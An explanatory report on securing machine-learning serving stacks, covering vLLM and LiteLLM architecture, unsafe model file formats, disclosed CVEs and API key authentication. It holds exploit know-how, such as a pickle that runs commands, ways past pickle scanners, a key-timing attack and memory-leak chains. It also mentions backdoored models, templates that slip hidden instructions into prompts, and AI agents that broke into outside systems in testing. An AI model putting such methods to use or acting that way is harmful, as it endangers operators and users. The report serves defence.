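# Securing machine-learning services: API protection, dependency auditing and patching of model-serving software

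## What a model-serving system is and what can go wrong with it

A model-serving system is the software that loads a trained machine-learning model and answers requests to it over a network. When a customer types a question into a company's chatbot, the serving system receives the text, runs the model on it and sends back the answer. The large AI companies run serving systems for their own models. Many other organisations now run them too, because developers publish free serving software and open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud-security vendor Wiz, reports that 63% of cloud environments have self-hosted models.

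A model-serving system is in most respects an ordinary web server, and intruders get into it by ordinary means. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes the risks as "often mundane in mechanism but severe in consequence." For instance, an operator might leave a server without a password, or leave a configuration file where anyone on the internet can read it. The software is also young and changes quickly, and many people run it outside the hardened environments where companies keep their other services.

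### One request through a small company's system

Suppose a small company wants its own chat assistant and picks an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters. The weights take roughly 810 gigabytes. An H100, a common type of GPU (the processor that runs most large models), has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them is too small. The company rents two of these servers, and each of the sixteen GPUs holds about 50 gigabytes of weights, as in an example from vLLM's *Architecture Overview*. The servers run vLLM, an open-source inference engine (a program that loads a model onto processors and runs it for many callers at once). LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, runs on a separate small machine in front of vLLM, where it checks callers' keys and forwards their requests. Both projects publish instructions for this combination. The company also has accounts with OpenAI and Anthropic,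 and LiteLLM sends requests there when the company's own servers fail.

The client, the program on the caller's side, sends a request with an API key, a secret string that identifies the caller. LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* lists the steps that follow. The gateway looks up the key, first in a fast cache and then in a database, and checks that it is valid and within its budget. It then applies the rate limits, which cap requests and tokens per minute for the key, its user, the user's team and the gateway as a whole. (A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word.) A router picks a server that has the requested model, tries another if the first fails, and can switch to a different model if no server responds.

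The keys that callers hold work only at the gateway. An administrator creates them with a master key, and LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* explains how to give each one an expiry date, a budget and a list of models. The company's keys for OpenAI and Anthropic stay inside the gateway. To reach the company's own servers, LiteLLM needs only a model name and a network address, and LiteLLM's *VLLM* describes a key as optional.

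The request now reaches vLLM's API server, the process that handles web traffic. Its developers built it with FastAPI, a Python web framework that runs on another framework, Starlette. According to Honeybadger's *Starlette vs FastAPI*, Starlette does the routing (it matches each web address to the function that answers it) and runs the middleware, which is code that handles every request on its way to that function. Middleware often includes the code that checks API keys. FastAPI adds conveniences such as reading parameters and generating documentation.

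The API server converts the text into tokens and sends them through a message socket, a channel between running programs, to a second process, the engine core. *Life of a Request in vLLM V1* traces this hand-over in the source code. The work is split between two processes for speed. A small model can finish a step in about five milliseconds on an H100, according to the announcement of vLLM's current architecture, so handling web traffic and text conversion in the same process as the engine would leave an expensive GPU waiting.

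The engine core runs a continuous loop. At each step, its scheduler chooses which requests to advance. The engine core also manages the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the engine doesn't have to recompute them. When two requests begin with the same words, the second can reuse results from the first. The engine core then sends the work to the GPU workers, one process per GPU. The company therefore runs eighteen processes: one API server, one engine core and sixteen workers. It puts some of the model's layers on the first server and the rest on the second, and splits each layer across the eight GPUs of its server. vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling* describes this as the usual practice. The two servers have to exchange data at every step. If the model fit on one server, the company could put a full copy on each, but message sockets would still connect the copies behind a single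 web address in the simplest arrangement that vLLM's *Data Parallel Deployment* describes. Finished tokens go back to the API server, which turns them into text and streams it through the gateway to the client.

vLLM first has to get the model, which by default it downloads from a hub, a public website for sharing models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, hosts more than two million models. According to vLLM's *Integration with Hugging Face*, vLLM fetches a configuration file that names the type of model, the files for converting text into tokens, and the weights. Some models also come with their own Python code, which vLLM runs only if the operator has turned on the "trust remote code" option.

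### Where outsiders can put something in

Outside input enters this installation at four points: requests, model files, packages and the network sockets between its parts.

A caller controls more of a request than its text. One parameter sets how many answers the server generates to the same question, and a very large value can exhaust the server's memory. A caller can also include a link to a picture. Depending on the model's provider, LiteLLM either passes the link along or downloads the picture itself, and vLLM can download pictures too. An attacker may send a link to an address that only the server can reach, such as the internal service from which a cloud machine obtains its credentials. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery. vLLM's guide for operators, *Security*, recommends guarding against it with a list of permitted domains.

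Model files come from strangers unless the company trained the model itself. To load a file, a program turns stored bytes back into objects it can use, a step called deserialization. This is dangerous when the bytes can specify code to run, as they can in pickle, the Python format of many older model files. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and their description. vLLM looks for safetensors files first and falls back to the older PyTorch format if it finds none. A malicious file or message can let an attacker run commands on the server over the network, which is called remote code execution. Few flaws are worse, because the attacker can then do nearly anything the server's own software can do.

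Packages are ready-made pieces of code that developers assemble into programs. A program's dependencies are the packages it needs in order to run, plus every package that those packages need in turn. The company chose vLLM and LiteLLM, and both depend on Starlette, a package the company did not choose and may never have heard of. Attackers sometimes plant malicious code in a package, as they did with LiteLLM, but more often a dependency contains an unintentional flaw.

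OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026) describes a flaw in Starlette that could let a caller without a key reach functions that the operator had meant to close. An auditor from the security firm X41 D-Sec found it while examining vLLM in an audit that OSTIF managed. Starlette routed requests using the path that the caller had requested, but middleware that checked permissions could read a second version of the path, which Starlette rebuilt partly from a header that the caller also controlled. A malformed header made the two paths differ, so the check approved one address while the router opened another.

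This flaw is identified as CVE-2026-48710. A CVE number is a public label that lets everyone refer to the same disclosed software flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48710* (2026) describes the fault and the affected package, and lists further references. SecWest's *BadHost* gives the flaw's CVSS severity score as 6.5 out of 10, "Moderate", but argues that this materially understates the effect on other software. OSTIF agrees. The harm depends on what the check protects, which may be a page of statistics on one website or the management of every key on a gateway. Later events favour the auditors' view. Wiz reports that attackers can combine the Starlette flaw with one in LiteLLM to get remote code execution without any key, and outside researchers have linked a ransomware group to attacks that use the pair.

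Internal sockets are easy to forget because customers never use them. Traffic between the company's two servers is insecure by default, according to vLLM. Some of it uses the distributed messaging in PyTorch, the library that does the model's arithmetic. This messaging has no authorization or encryption and accepts connections from anywhere. PyTorch's developers left out authorization for performance and intended the feature only for private networks. The servers also exchange data in a format that an intruder on that network can exploit to run code, according to vLLM's instructions for multi-server installations. Even an installation on one machine may be exposed, since PyTorch can open a socket that listens on every network the machine has joined. If the hosting firm gives each rented server a public address and nobody sets up a firewall, anyone on the internet can connect to that socket.

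### What attackers want

Provider credentials are probably the most valuable thing an attacker could steal from the company's system. A gateway such as LiteLLM can hold the keys for every model provider it forwards requests to, and Wiz says the gateway may also have permissions in the company's cloud account. An attacker who steals the OpenAI key can run up the company's bill without accessing its servers again.

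Attackers may want a server only for its computing time. Some who broke into Wiz's decoy servers installed programs that mine cryptocurrency, and others checked which commercial models they could use at the owner's expense. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists GPU hijacking, model theft and model deletion among the dangers of Ollama, a popular program for running models that answers requests without authentication by default. Theft would do little harm to the company in the example, since anyone can download the same weights, but the harm would be serious if the company had trained the model further on its own documents. An intruder who can replace the weights can also change how the model answers, and users may not notice.

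Users' data passes through every part of the stack. Someone who controls the gateway can read whole conversations, while a caller with an ordinary key may learn something from the shared KV cache, because a prompt already in the cache gets a faster answer. Other attackers only want to disrupt the service, which they can do by pausing the engine or filling its memory. Attackers can also be AI agents, some of which broke into outside systems while being tested in 2026.

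### How operators protect a serving system

The first practice is to authenticate callers and limit how much each can use, so that every request can be traced to a caller and no caller can use up the whole service. The gateway in the example does this, but only for requests that pass through it. vLLM's own key check leaves some of its web server's endpoints open, including some that run the model and some that pause it. The vLLM project therefore advises operators to put a proxy in front of the server that allows requests only to listed endpoints.

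A second measure is to control which packages and model files enter the system by pinning exact versions, keeping an inventory, and preferring file formats that cannot run code. However, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) cites work in which a maliciously trained model passed the standard checks and could still be controlled with inputs the attacker had chosen. A safe format protects the server from code in the file but does not remove malicious behavior the model has learned.

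Operators also have to patch, or install corrected versions. Patching Starlette took more than one command because many AI programs ship in containers (sealed bundles of software) with their own copy of it. A list of the packages on the host machine does not show those copies, as OSTIF notes, so operators had to inspect and rebuild the containers. Operators also have little time, because in Wiz's experience attackers often start working on an attack when a fix appears in a project's public code, before the flaw has a CVE number.

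Isolation limits the damage when the other measures fail. The company can put its two servers on a private network and block all incoming connections except those to the API server. If it had also placed a web proxy such as nginx in front of LiteLLM, attackers probably could not have exploited the Starlette flaw even before the patch, because nginx rejects the malformed header by default. Isolating customers from each other is harder. vLLM does not separate callers who share one server process, so its developers recommend running a separate copy of vLLM for each customer whose data must be kept separate. A small company is unlikely to pay for multiple copies of a model that fills sixteen GPUs.

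### Kinds of evidence and their blind spots

Some evidence about these attacks comes from reading designs and code, as X41 did with vLLM. This can establish what a program permits, but not how many operators run it that way. Records of disclosed flaws cover more projects, but they also reflect where people have looked, so a project with many CVEs may simply have had more auditors. Researchers also run laboratory tests in which they attack systems they have set up themselves. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026), for example, tested vLLM and SGLang, another inference engine, with an automated tool that searches for inputs that cause failures. Such tests can show that an attack works, but their settings may differ from those of real services, and this study leaves other engines and distributed installations to later work.

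Other researchers scan the internet to count the servers that anyone can reach. Hou and colleagues, for example, searched an index of internet-connected machines for the page titles and port numbers typical of fifteen programs. Scans miss everything on private networks, and a page title does not show whether a server belongs to a hospital or a hobbyist. Decoy servers, or honeypots, record what attackers do, but they mostly record attackers who try every address they can find. An intruder targeting one company has no reason to visit a decoy. The records can also have gaps. Wiz did not capture the wording of some malicious prompts and published a reconstruction. An incident report describes one real break-in in detail, often from the victim's side, but it cannot show whether that break-in was typical.

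Repository studies count packages, versions and model files in public collections. They can cover thousands of projects, but a file in a repository may never run anywhere. Download figures have the same weakness. Friedman points out in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, including requests from automated systems, and that the totals do not measure production use. Surveys and studies of developers' own reports give a closer view of daily practice. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) draws on security discussions from community platforms, so it can include only problems that someone noticed and decided to post.

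Security vendors produce much of this evidence, especially the decoy studies, and they also sell the remedies. Wiz's account of its decoys, for example, ends with a list of its products. The findings are still useful, but some deserve more trust than others. Other researchers can test a published flaw or look for a malware address in their own logs. It is much harder for an outsider to check a figure such as the 63% of cloud environments with self-hosted models, and vendors benefit when such figures are high.

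## Model file formats: when loading a model runs code

A model's weights are numbers, and a program can load them without running any code from the file. But shared model files usually hold more than weights, because the program also needs information on how to arrange the numbers, what type of model they belong to and how to turn a conversation into input. Developers have often stored this information in executable forms. Whether a file can run code depends on its format and on the program that reads it, so most of the evidence here comes from specifications and source code.

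### Pickle

Pickle is Python's built-in way to save objects. A pickle is a small program that Python's pickle module runs to rebuild the object. This lets pickle handle objects as different as a list of names and a trained network without a fixed layout for each kind. PyTorch's own file format is a container with pickles inside, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks.

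The machine works on a stack, a pile of values that grows and shrinks at the top. Most instructions push something simple, such as a number or a piece of text. Two of them do more. GLOBAL takes the name of a module and of a function in it, imports the function and pushes it onto the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and pushes the result. Python's documentation illustrates the danger with a harmless pickle of six instructions:

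| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top at right) |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL "os", "system" | Imports the function that runs operating-system commands | function |
| MARK | Pushes a marker | function, marker |
| STRING "echo hello world" | Pushes the text | function, marker, text |
| TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into a list of arguments | function, arguments |
| REDUCE | Calls the function, so the computer prints "hello world" | return value |
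| STOP | Returns the top value to Python as the loaded object | empty |

A command embedded in a pickle file runs while Python is still reading the file, so inspecting the object afterwards is too late. The pickle can then build a working model, leaving the user no reason to suspect anything.

Python's developers deliberately let pickle files call functions, because many of the objects that people save with pickle could not be saved otherwise. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library that keeps a model's weights in a separate file. The saved object names the function that reads this file, and Python has to call that function to rebuild the object. Python's developers therefore warn users in the module's documentation: ["Only unpickle data you trust."]

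Hubs and security companies run scanners that read a pickle without executing it and check it for functions on a list of dangerous ones. No such list can be complete, because the pickle instruction GLOBAL can import from any package on the machine, and the list's author can't know what every user has installed. Some functions that look harmless will call another function if they receive its name as an argument. The same function can also have several names, because when one Python module imports another, the second can be reached through the first. Kellas and colleagues got two malicious models past leading scanners, one by using functions the scanners did not list and the other by calling listed functions indirectly.

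*Security of Python’s pickle and marshal modules* mentions a pickle that replaces a program's password check with a version that also sends each password to a server. A scanner that looks for operating-system commands might miss it.

A list of permitted functions avoids most of these difficulties because the loader blocks any function not on the list, including those its developers did not anticipate. However, it also rejects some harmless models that use unlisted functions.

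### PyTorch's restricted loader and its bypass

Python lets developers replace the step in which the pickle machine looks up an imported name. PyTorch uses a restricted machine built on this principle when a program calls its loading function, `torch.load`, with `weights_only=True`. This machine permits only a short list of types and functions, mainly those needed to rebuild tensors (arrays of numbers), so the pickle in the table above would fail at its first instruction. PyTorch introduced the setting in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6.

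The list suits models saved with PyTorch alone. Models from libraries that add their own types fail to load unless users extend the list, and users have to decide for themselves which additions are safe. Some maintainers have turned the restriction off instead. Kellas and colleagues found that the developers of flair, a text-processing library, did this inside its loading function, so a person who follows flair's instructions gets unrestricted loading without asking for it.

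In *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, Alibaba Cloud engineers Zhou and Song (2025) showed that the `weights_only=True` setting itself had a security flaw. Even with it on, `torch.load` accepted a second kind of file, TorchScript, which is PyTorch's format for saving a model as a program. A TorchScript archive contains Python source files as well as pickles, according to *PAIT-TCHST-301*, an entry in Palo Alto Networks' database of model threats. PyTorch sent these archives to a separate engine, which the list of permitted pickle functions did not restrict.

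PyTorch's TorchScript engine has more than 2,000 built-in operations, two of which could write and read files, according to Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, a summary of the same researchers' talk at another conference. Zhou and Song built on these to achieve remote code execution, including on vLLM and on Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models.

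*CVE-2025-32434* (2025), the flaw's entry in the open vulnerability database OSV, lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected and 2.6.0 as the corrected version. That release both fixed the flaw in the restricted loader and made the loader the default. PyTorch's documentation had described the restricted setting as safe, as the finder points out in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, so the flaw exposed the developers who had taken the trouble to use it. Conference Intel adds that some projects had pinned an older version of PyTorch and stayed vulnerable long after the fix. Pinning protects a project from a malicious update, but it also keeps old flaws in place until somebody changes the pin.

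Zhou later found a different kind of flaw, CVE-2026-24747, in the restricted pickle machine. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, PyTorch did not check that an instruction meant for dictionaries was applied only to dictionaries, or that the number of elements a file listed matched the amount of data it contained. A crafted file could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code without naming any forbidden function. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes the flaw, so operators who rely on `weights_only` need at least that version.

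Keras, another neural-network library, also lets a model's author save Python code inside the model, in what is called a Lambda layer. Kellas and colleagues list H5, Keras's older file format, among those that allow executable content. Recent versions of Keras refuse to load Lambda layers unless the user turns off the `safe_mode` setting. But a vulnerability, CVE-2025-1550, let an attacker name other Python functions in the model's configuration, and Keras would call them even with `safe_mode` on.

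### Safetensors

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a replacement for pickle. Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors* specifies a file with three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header follows in JSON, a common notation for structured data, and lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and where its data begins and ends. The rest of the file is raw numbers.

Docs.rs' *safetensors/tensor.rs*, the source code of the standard reader, contains a complete example in 84 bytes:

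```
bytes 0-7      60
bytes 8-67     {"test":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
bytes 68-83    0 0 0 0
```

The header is 60 characters long. It describes one tensor, "test", with two rows and two columns of 32-bit integers. Each integer takes four bytes, so the four integers take 16 bytes, which matches the offsets 0 and 16. The three parts add up to 8 + 60 + 16 = 84 bytes.

The reader does this arithmetic for every file. It rejects a header that is larger than 100 million bytes or runs past the end of the file. Each tensor must start exactly where the previous one ended, and the last must end where the file ends, so tensors cannot overlap or have extra data hidden between them. The reader also computes each tensor's size from its shape and compares it with the offsets. If an attacker changed the shape in the example to [2,200], the tensor would need 1,600 bytes, and the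 reader would reject the file because the offsets allow for only 16.

A file in this layout cannot name a function for the software that reads it to call, so the attack that works on pickle does not work here. That software is also written in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent most memory errors. Kellas and colleagues note that the format has had independent security audits.

The format does not protect against wrong or poisoned weights. A publisher's signature would show that nobody had altered the file since its release, but not that the publisher was honest. The checks are also part of one parser, so developers who write their own code to read the format have to reimplement them and can get them wrong.

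Programs need configuration as well as weights, and the configuration has caused more trouble in practice. Unit 42 found that three open-source libraries, published by NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple, could run code from a model's configuration. Two of them, Salesforce's uni2TS and Apple's ml-flextok, work only with safetensors. All three passed settings from the model to Hydra, a configuration library maintained by Meta. The developers wanted Hydra to create objects of their own types, which the settings named, but Hydra's function accepted the name of any Python function and called it with whatever arguments the settings supplied. The settings could therefore do in a text file what GLOBAL and REDUCE do in a pickle.

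With uni2TS, the dangerous settings would be in a configuration file next to the weights. Ml-flextok could also read them from the safetensors file itself, because the header has room for free-form text. The safetensors reader does nothing with this text, but it became dangerous when another program acted on it.

The repairs show again why lists of forbidden functions fail. Hydra's maintainers added a list of forbidden names, but Unit 42 evaded it with the alternative names that Python's imports create. NVIDIA instead used a list of permitted packages for its NeMo library. NeMo also imports each object and checks what it is, since a name that begins with "nemo" may lead to a function from another package. Salesforce and Apple also added lists of permitted items.

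As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious models that used these flaws. Unit 42 belongs to a company that sells a product for detecting such models, but all three vendors changed their code, and two issued CVEs. Other libraries may work the same way. In October 2025 Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way. It did not establish how many of those pass settings from an untrusted model to Hydra.

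### GGUF and the sizes that a file gives

GGUF is the file format used by llama.cpp, an inference engine that runs on ordinary computers as well as GPUs, and by Ollama, which uses llama.cpp to run models. Like safetensors, it stores numbers with a description of them. The file begins with a header containing the version, the number of tensors and settings, then lists each tensor's name, dimensions, number type and position, and ends with the data.

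GGUF has no equivalent of GLOBAL, so a file can't simply name a function and have it called. Its risks come from the programs that read it. One of them, llama.cpp, is written in C and C++, where the programmer reserves and releases memory by hand. A C program that reserves room for a hundred numbers and then copies in a thousand will usually overwrite whatever comes next in memory. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) explains that the sizes in a GGUF header determine how much memory the program reserves and how far it reads. If the program does not check those sizes against the real length of the data, whoever made the file controls both.

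Multiplying a tensor's dimensions can also cause an overflow. If a file describes a tensor with 4,294,967,296 rows and the same number of columns, the product is 2 to the power of 64, one more than the largest whole number that fits in 64 bits. In C, the result wraps round to zero without an error, and a program might then reserve no memory for a tensor that the file describes as enormous. The safetensors reader avoids this by stopping with an error whenever a multiplication overflows.

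Researchers have known about such flaws in GGUF readers for years. In 2024 Neil Archibald reported several that could corrupt memory, which he attributed to "insufficient validation on the input file". According to Willison in *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, the maintainers fixed them within a week. Tokarev and Itach got a slower response when they reported ten flaws in llama.cpp, some in its file handling and others in its web server and Android code. Five were still unpatched when they checked on June 1, 2026, and they published their own patches.

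#### Bleeding Llama

The best-documented recent case is CVE-2026-7482, a flaw in Ollama with a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a technical report by Cyera, the security company that discovered the flaw, traces it through the source code.

Ollama lets a caller upload a GGUF file and create a new model from it. The caller can also ask Ollama to convert the model to a different number format, usually to make it smaller. Ollama converts each tensor in a loop. It calculated how many numbers to convert by multiplying the dimensions given in the file, but never checked that the upload contained that many.

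In Cyera's demonstration, the file described a tensor of one million numbers but contained only a fraction of them. At two bytes per number, the loop read two million bytes. It soon ran past the end of the file's data into neighbouring memory, where Ollama kept material from other people's requests. Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read.

Ollama is written largely in Go, a language that normally stops a program when it reads outside its data. Go's `unsafe` package lets programmers bypass this protection to handle memory directly. Cyera found that Ollama used `unsafe` in one place, the code that contained the flaw.

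The conversion then wrote everything it had read into a new model file. Ollama can also send a model to another server, and it let the caller choose which one. An attacker could therefore collect the stolen memory with three requests and no password. Cyera's researchers recovered users' prompts, other models' system prompts, and environment variables, where operators often keep API keys.

The attacker in this case could obtain credentials, which many intruders are after, without running any code from the model file. The attacker also supplied that file, so downloading models only from reputable publishers does not protect an operator who lets strangers upload their own.

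In its advisory, Cyera describes the fix as comparing each tensor's element count with the actual size of its data before conversion starts. The safetensors reader makes essentially the same comparison. The flaw affects Ollama versions before 0.17.1, according to the official CVE description quoted in The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026). Cyera recommends that operators whose server was open to the internet also replace any keys that were in its memory, because a patch can't undo earlier leaks.

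Many operators probably did not know that they needed to update quickly. Cyera reported the flaw on February 2, 2026, and Ollama's developers shared a proposed fix on February 25 but left the researcher to obtain a CVE number. The researcher warned them that users would not recognise that an update was urgent without a security notice. MITRE, which runs the CVE system, had still not resolved the request in late April, so Cyera went to another body that can issue CVE numbers. The CVE appeared on May 1, more than two months after the proposed fix.

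### Chat templates

A language model continues a single stretch of text, so the serving system has to join the turns of a conversation into one text. It does this with a chat template, which adds the markers that the model's family uses between turns. Model publishers put the template in the metadata of a GGUF file or in a text file beside safetensors weights.

Most chat templates are small programs written in Jinja, a language for filling in web pages that has variables, conditions and loops. Loading the model usually only stores the template. The serving system runs it later, each time it receives a conversation.

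Jinja templates can access the Python objects around them unless the program runs them in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks such access. In 2024 the developers of llama-cpp-python, which connects llama.cpp to Python, fixed a vulnerability caused by the lack of a sandbox (CVE-2024-34359). The library ran the template stored in a GGUF file without one, so a malicious file could run commands on the server even if its weights were genuine.

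A sandbox prevents the template from accessing the server, but the template still controls the model's input. It could add a hidden instruction to every conversation, or only to those that contain a certain word. This would change the model's answers without changing its weights. Templates are short enough for a person to read, and an operator can replace the one in the file with a copy they have checked.

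### Python code beside the weights

Researchers often publish a new type of model before the common libraries support it. They can put the missing Python code in the same repository as the weights, and an `auto_map` entry in the model's configuration specifies which file and class the loading program should use. Python runs the file when the program imports it.

Transformers has the same `trust_remote_code` switch as vLLM, and it is off by default. Turning it on lets code from a model's repository run with all the permissions of the serving process. Anyone who has read the code and wants to use it should also pin the exact revision, since the repository's owner can change the code later. Three failures involving vLLM's switch became public in 2026.

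The most direct failure was CVE-2026-22807. When vLLM worked out a model's type, it loaded the code named in the model's `auto_map` entries without checking the switch, as OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) explains with the relevant lines of source code. The code ran as the server started, before it accepted any requests. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's database of flaws, notes that an attacker needed influence over the model, either on Hugging Face or in a local directory, but no access to the API. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0.

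That fix did not cover every route to the code. Two of vLLM's source files, for the model types NemotronVL and KimiK25, called Transformers to load part of the model. Corgea's *vLLM has Hardcoded Trust Override in Model Files* quotes the lines, which hardcoded `trust_remote_code=True`. For these two types, vLLM passed `True` to Transformers even if the operator had turned the setting off. Since vLLM reads the model type from the repository's configuration, an attacker could probably exploit this by declaring one of the two types there.

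Rapid7, a security company, lists this flaw as CVE-2026-4944 and calls it an incomplete fix for CVE-2026-22807 and for an earlier flaw from 2025. The developers first corrected the code that reads configurations, then the code that runs at startup, but each time the same mistake remained somewhere else. A switch of this kind works reliably only if every part of the code that should check it does so.

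The flaw has two CVE numbers, so anyone counting CVEs would count it twice, and the records could mislead an operator about which versions are affected. OSV's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.10.1 up to the fix in 0.18.0. CVE-2026-4944 came from the bug-reporting platform huntr and appeared two months later, on May 28, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026). Its description mentions only version 0.14.1, so an operator who read that record alone might think 0.15 was safe.

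The remaining failure, CVE-2026-41523, arose because Python skips `assert` statements, which stop a program if a condition is false, when it runs in optimised mode. Programmers use these statements mainly to catch their own mistakes during development, but vLLM's developers used one as a security check. Some models name an activation function, a simple mathematical step, in their configuration, and vLLM imports the function by name and calls it. For safety, the developers used an `assert` to require that the name begin with `torch.nn.modules.`, the part of PyTorch that contains such functions. An operator who turned on optimised mode to save a little time removed this check, and a model's configuration could then name any function on the machine.

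This flaw is narrower than the other two. According to vLLM's advisory, an attack requires a victim to load a malicious model that compares or classifies texts, on a server running in optimised mode. Replacing the `assert` with an ordinary condition that raises an error fixes the flaw, and NVD lists 0.22.0 as the first corrected version. A larger concern in the advisory is that the function that does the importing checks nothing itself. About 20 places in vLLM call it, so a developer who adds another call and forgets the check will create the same flaw again.

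Operators can rely less on the switch. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* recommends loading only trusted models and blocking the server's access to untrusted repositories. The company in the earlier example could download its model once, on a separate machine, and copy only the weights and settings to its servers. If those servers cannot reach Hugging Face and hold no Python files from the repository, a loader that ignores the switch has no repository code to run. This works only for models that vLLM already supports, which include most popular ones.

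The table sets out the formats by what they can do when a program loads them.

| Format | What runs on loading | Setting or measure that helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle, including older PyTorch files | Any function the file names | `weights_only=True`, with PyTorch 2.10.0 or later | Flaws in the restricted loader; libraries that turn it off |
| TorchScript | The model's own program, in PyTorch's TorchScript engine | PyTorch 2.6.0 or later, which closes the `weights_only` bypass; trusted sources only | Whatever the engine's operations permit, if the user loads the file deliberately |
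| Keras (H5 and .keras) | Python code in Lambda layers, if permitted | `safe_mode`, in a current version | Functions named in the configuration, if a check fails |
| Safetensors | Nothing from the file | The standard reader, which checks all sizes | Poisoned weights; programs that act on the metadata; code or templates beside the file |
| GGUF | Nothing by design | A current engine; no uploads from strangers | Memory errors in the reader; the chat template; poisoned weights |
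| Chat template, in GGUF or beside the weights | Usually nothing until the first conversation | A sandbox; an operator's own copy of the template | Hidden changes to the model's input |
| Repository with its own Python code | The code, if the switch is on | `trust_remote_code` off, vLLM 0.22.0 or later, no Python files on the server | Places in the loader that ignore the switch |

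## API authentication and rate limiting

An operator who has chosen a safe model file still has to control who may send requests to the model and how much each caller may use. Researchers have found ways to bypass both controls in vLLM. One exploited a fault in how a library rebuilt web addresses, and another used an audio file that stayed within the size limit.

### How a gateway issues, checks and withdraws a key

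A gateway makes an API key by taking random bytes from the operating system and writing them out as text. A key of 32 random letters and digits has 62^32 possible values, about 2 × 10^57, so nobody can find a valid key by trying them all. The gateway shows the key to its owner once and then stores only a hash, a fixed-length value that is easy to compute from the key but practically impossible to reverse. When a request arrives, the gateway hashes the key in it and looks for the result in its database. A fast hash function is good enough for a random key, though passwords need a deliberately slow one because people choose passwords that are easy to guess.

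Hashing callers' keys protects them if an intruder copies the database, because the intruder can't send requests with a hash. Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway in which the intruders read the database credentials from the gateway's environment variables, connected to the database and copied its tables of models and callers' keys.

The provider's keys can't be hashed, because the gateway has to send OpenAI the real key. The same intruders also collected provider keys. Microsoft recommends keeping these in a managed secret store instead of in environment variables. The store is a separate service that releases credentials to approved programs. An intruder who fully controls the gateway can probably still request the keys, but has to do more than read one file, and the store can log the request.

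The gateway also has to compare keys without revealing how close a wrong one is. An ordinary text comparison stops at the first character that differs, so it takes slightly longer when more of the opening characters are right. An attacker who can measure this could try all 62 possibilities for the first character, keep the slowest and move on to the second. For a 32-character key, that takes at most 62 × 32 = 1,984 guesses, each repeated many times to average out network delays. vLLM had this weakness before version 0.11.0rc2, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-59425* (2025). The security company Miggo explains that the developers fixed it by hashing the offered key and comparing the hashes with a function that always takes the same time. Two keys that differ in one character have completely different hashes, so a nearly correct guess takes no longer to reject than any other.

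The gateway stores each key's hash with its budget, expiry date and list of permitted models. Someone who steals a key limited to one model, $50 a month and 90 days can use only that model, within those limits. Microsoft advises giving every team its own key with a spending limit, and never sharing the master key. To revoke a key, an administrator deletes or blocks its record. If the gateway caches recent keys, it must also clear the key's cache entry, or the key will keep working until the entry expires. Replacing a key without interrupting service requires a short period when both the old and new keys work.

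Because callers never see the provider's key, an administrator can revoke one gateway key when an employee leaves without affecting other callers. However, the gateway becomes a very attractive target. It also has to check both who each caller is and what they may do. Palmer (2026) reports in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* that a missing permission check in LiteLLM let ordinary users reach administrative functions.

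vLLM's own key is much cruder. The operator sets it when starting the server, and it has no budget or list of models. It is best treated as a password between the gateway and the engine. If the operator leaves it out, anyone who gets onto the private network can send requests straight to vLLM and avoid every budget in the gateway.

### Alternatives to a permanent key

Anyone who obtains an API key can use it, and keys often leak through published code and exposed configuration files. Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication* calls a key "basic protection" and recommends adding TLS, the encryption used for secure websites, so that nobody can read the key in transit.

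A short-lived access token limits how long a thief can use it. The caller first proves its identity to a login service or cloud platform, which issues a signed token that names the caller, the service it wants to use and an expiry time, perhaps an hour away. The gateway checks the signature with the issuer's public key. It must also check that the token names the right service, since otherwise a token issued for another company program would work on the gateway. If the cloud platform can vouch for the machine on which the client runs, the client doesn't need a permanent secret in its configuration.

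In ordinary TLS, only the server proves its identity with a certificate. Mutual TLS requires the client to do the same. The client proves that it owns its certificate by signing part of the opening exchange with a private key that it never sends, so someone who records the whole exchange learns nothing that would let them connect. Mutual TLS is harder to administer because someone has to issue and renew a certificate for every client.

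| Method | What the caller sends | What a thief gains | How access ends | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The secret itself | Access until someone notices | The operator deletes the record | Small services; most model providers |
| Short-lived access token | A signed statement | Access until it expires | It expires; earlier withdrawal needs an extra lookup | Employees and programs that already have a company or cloud login |
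| Mutual TLS | Proof that it holds a private key | Nothing, unless the thief copies the private key | The certificate expires or the server rejects it | A few known machines |

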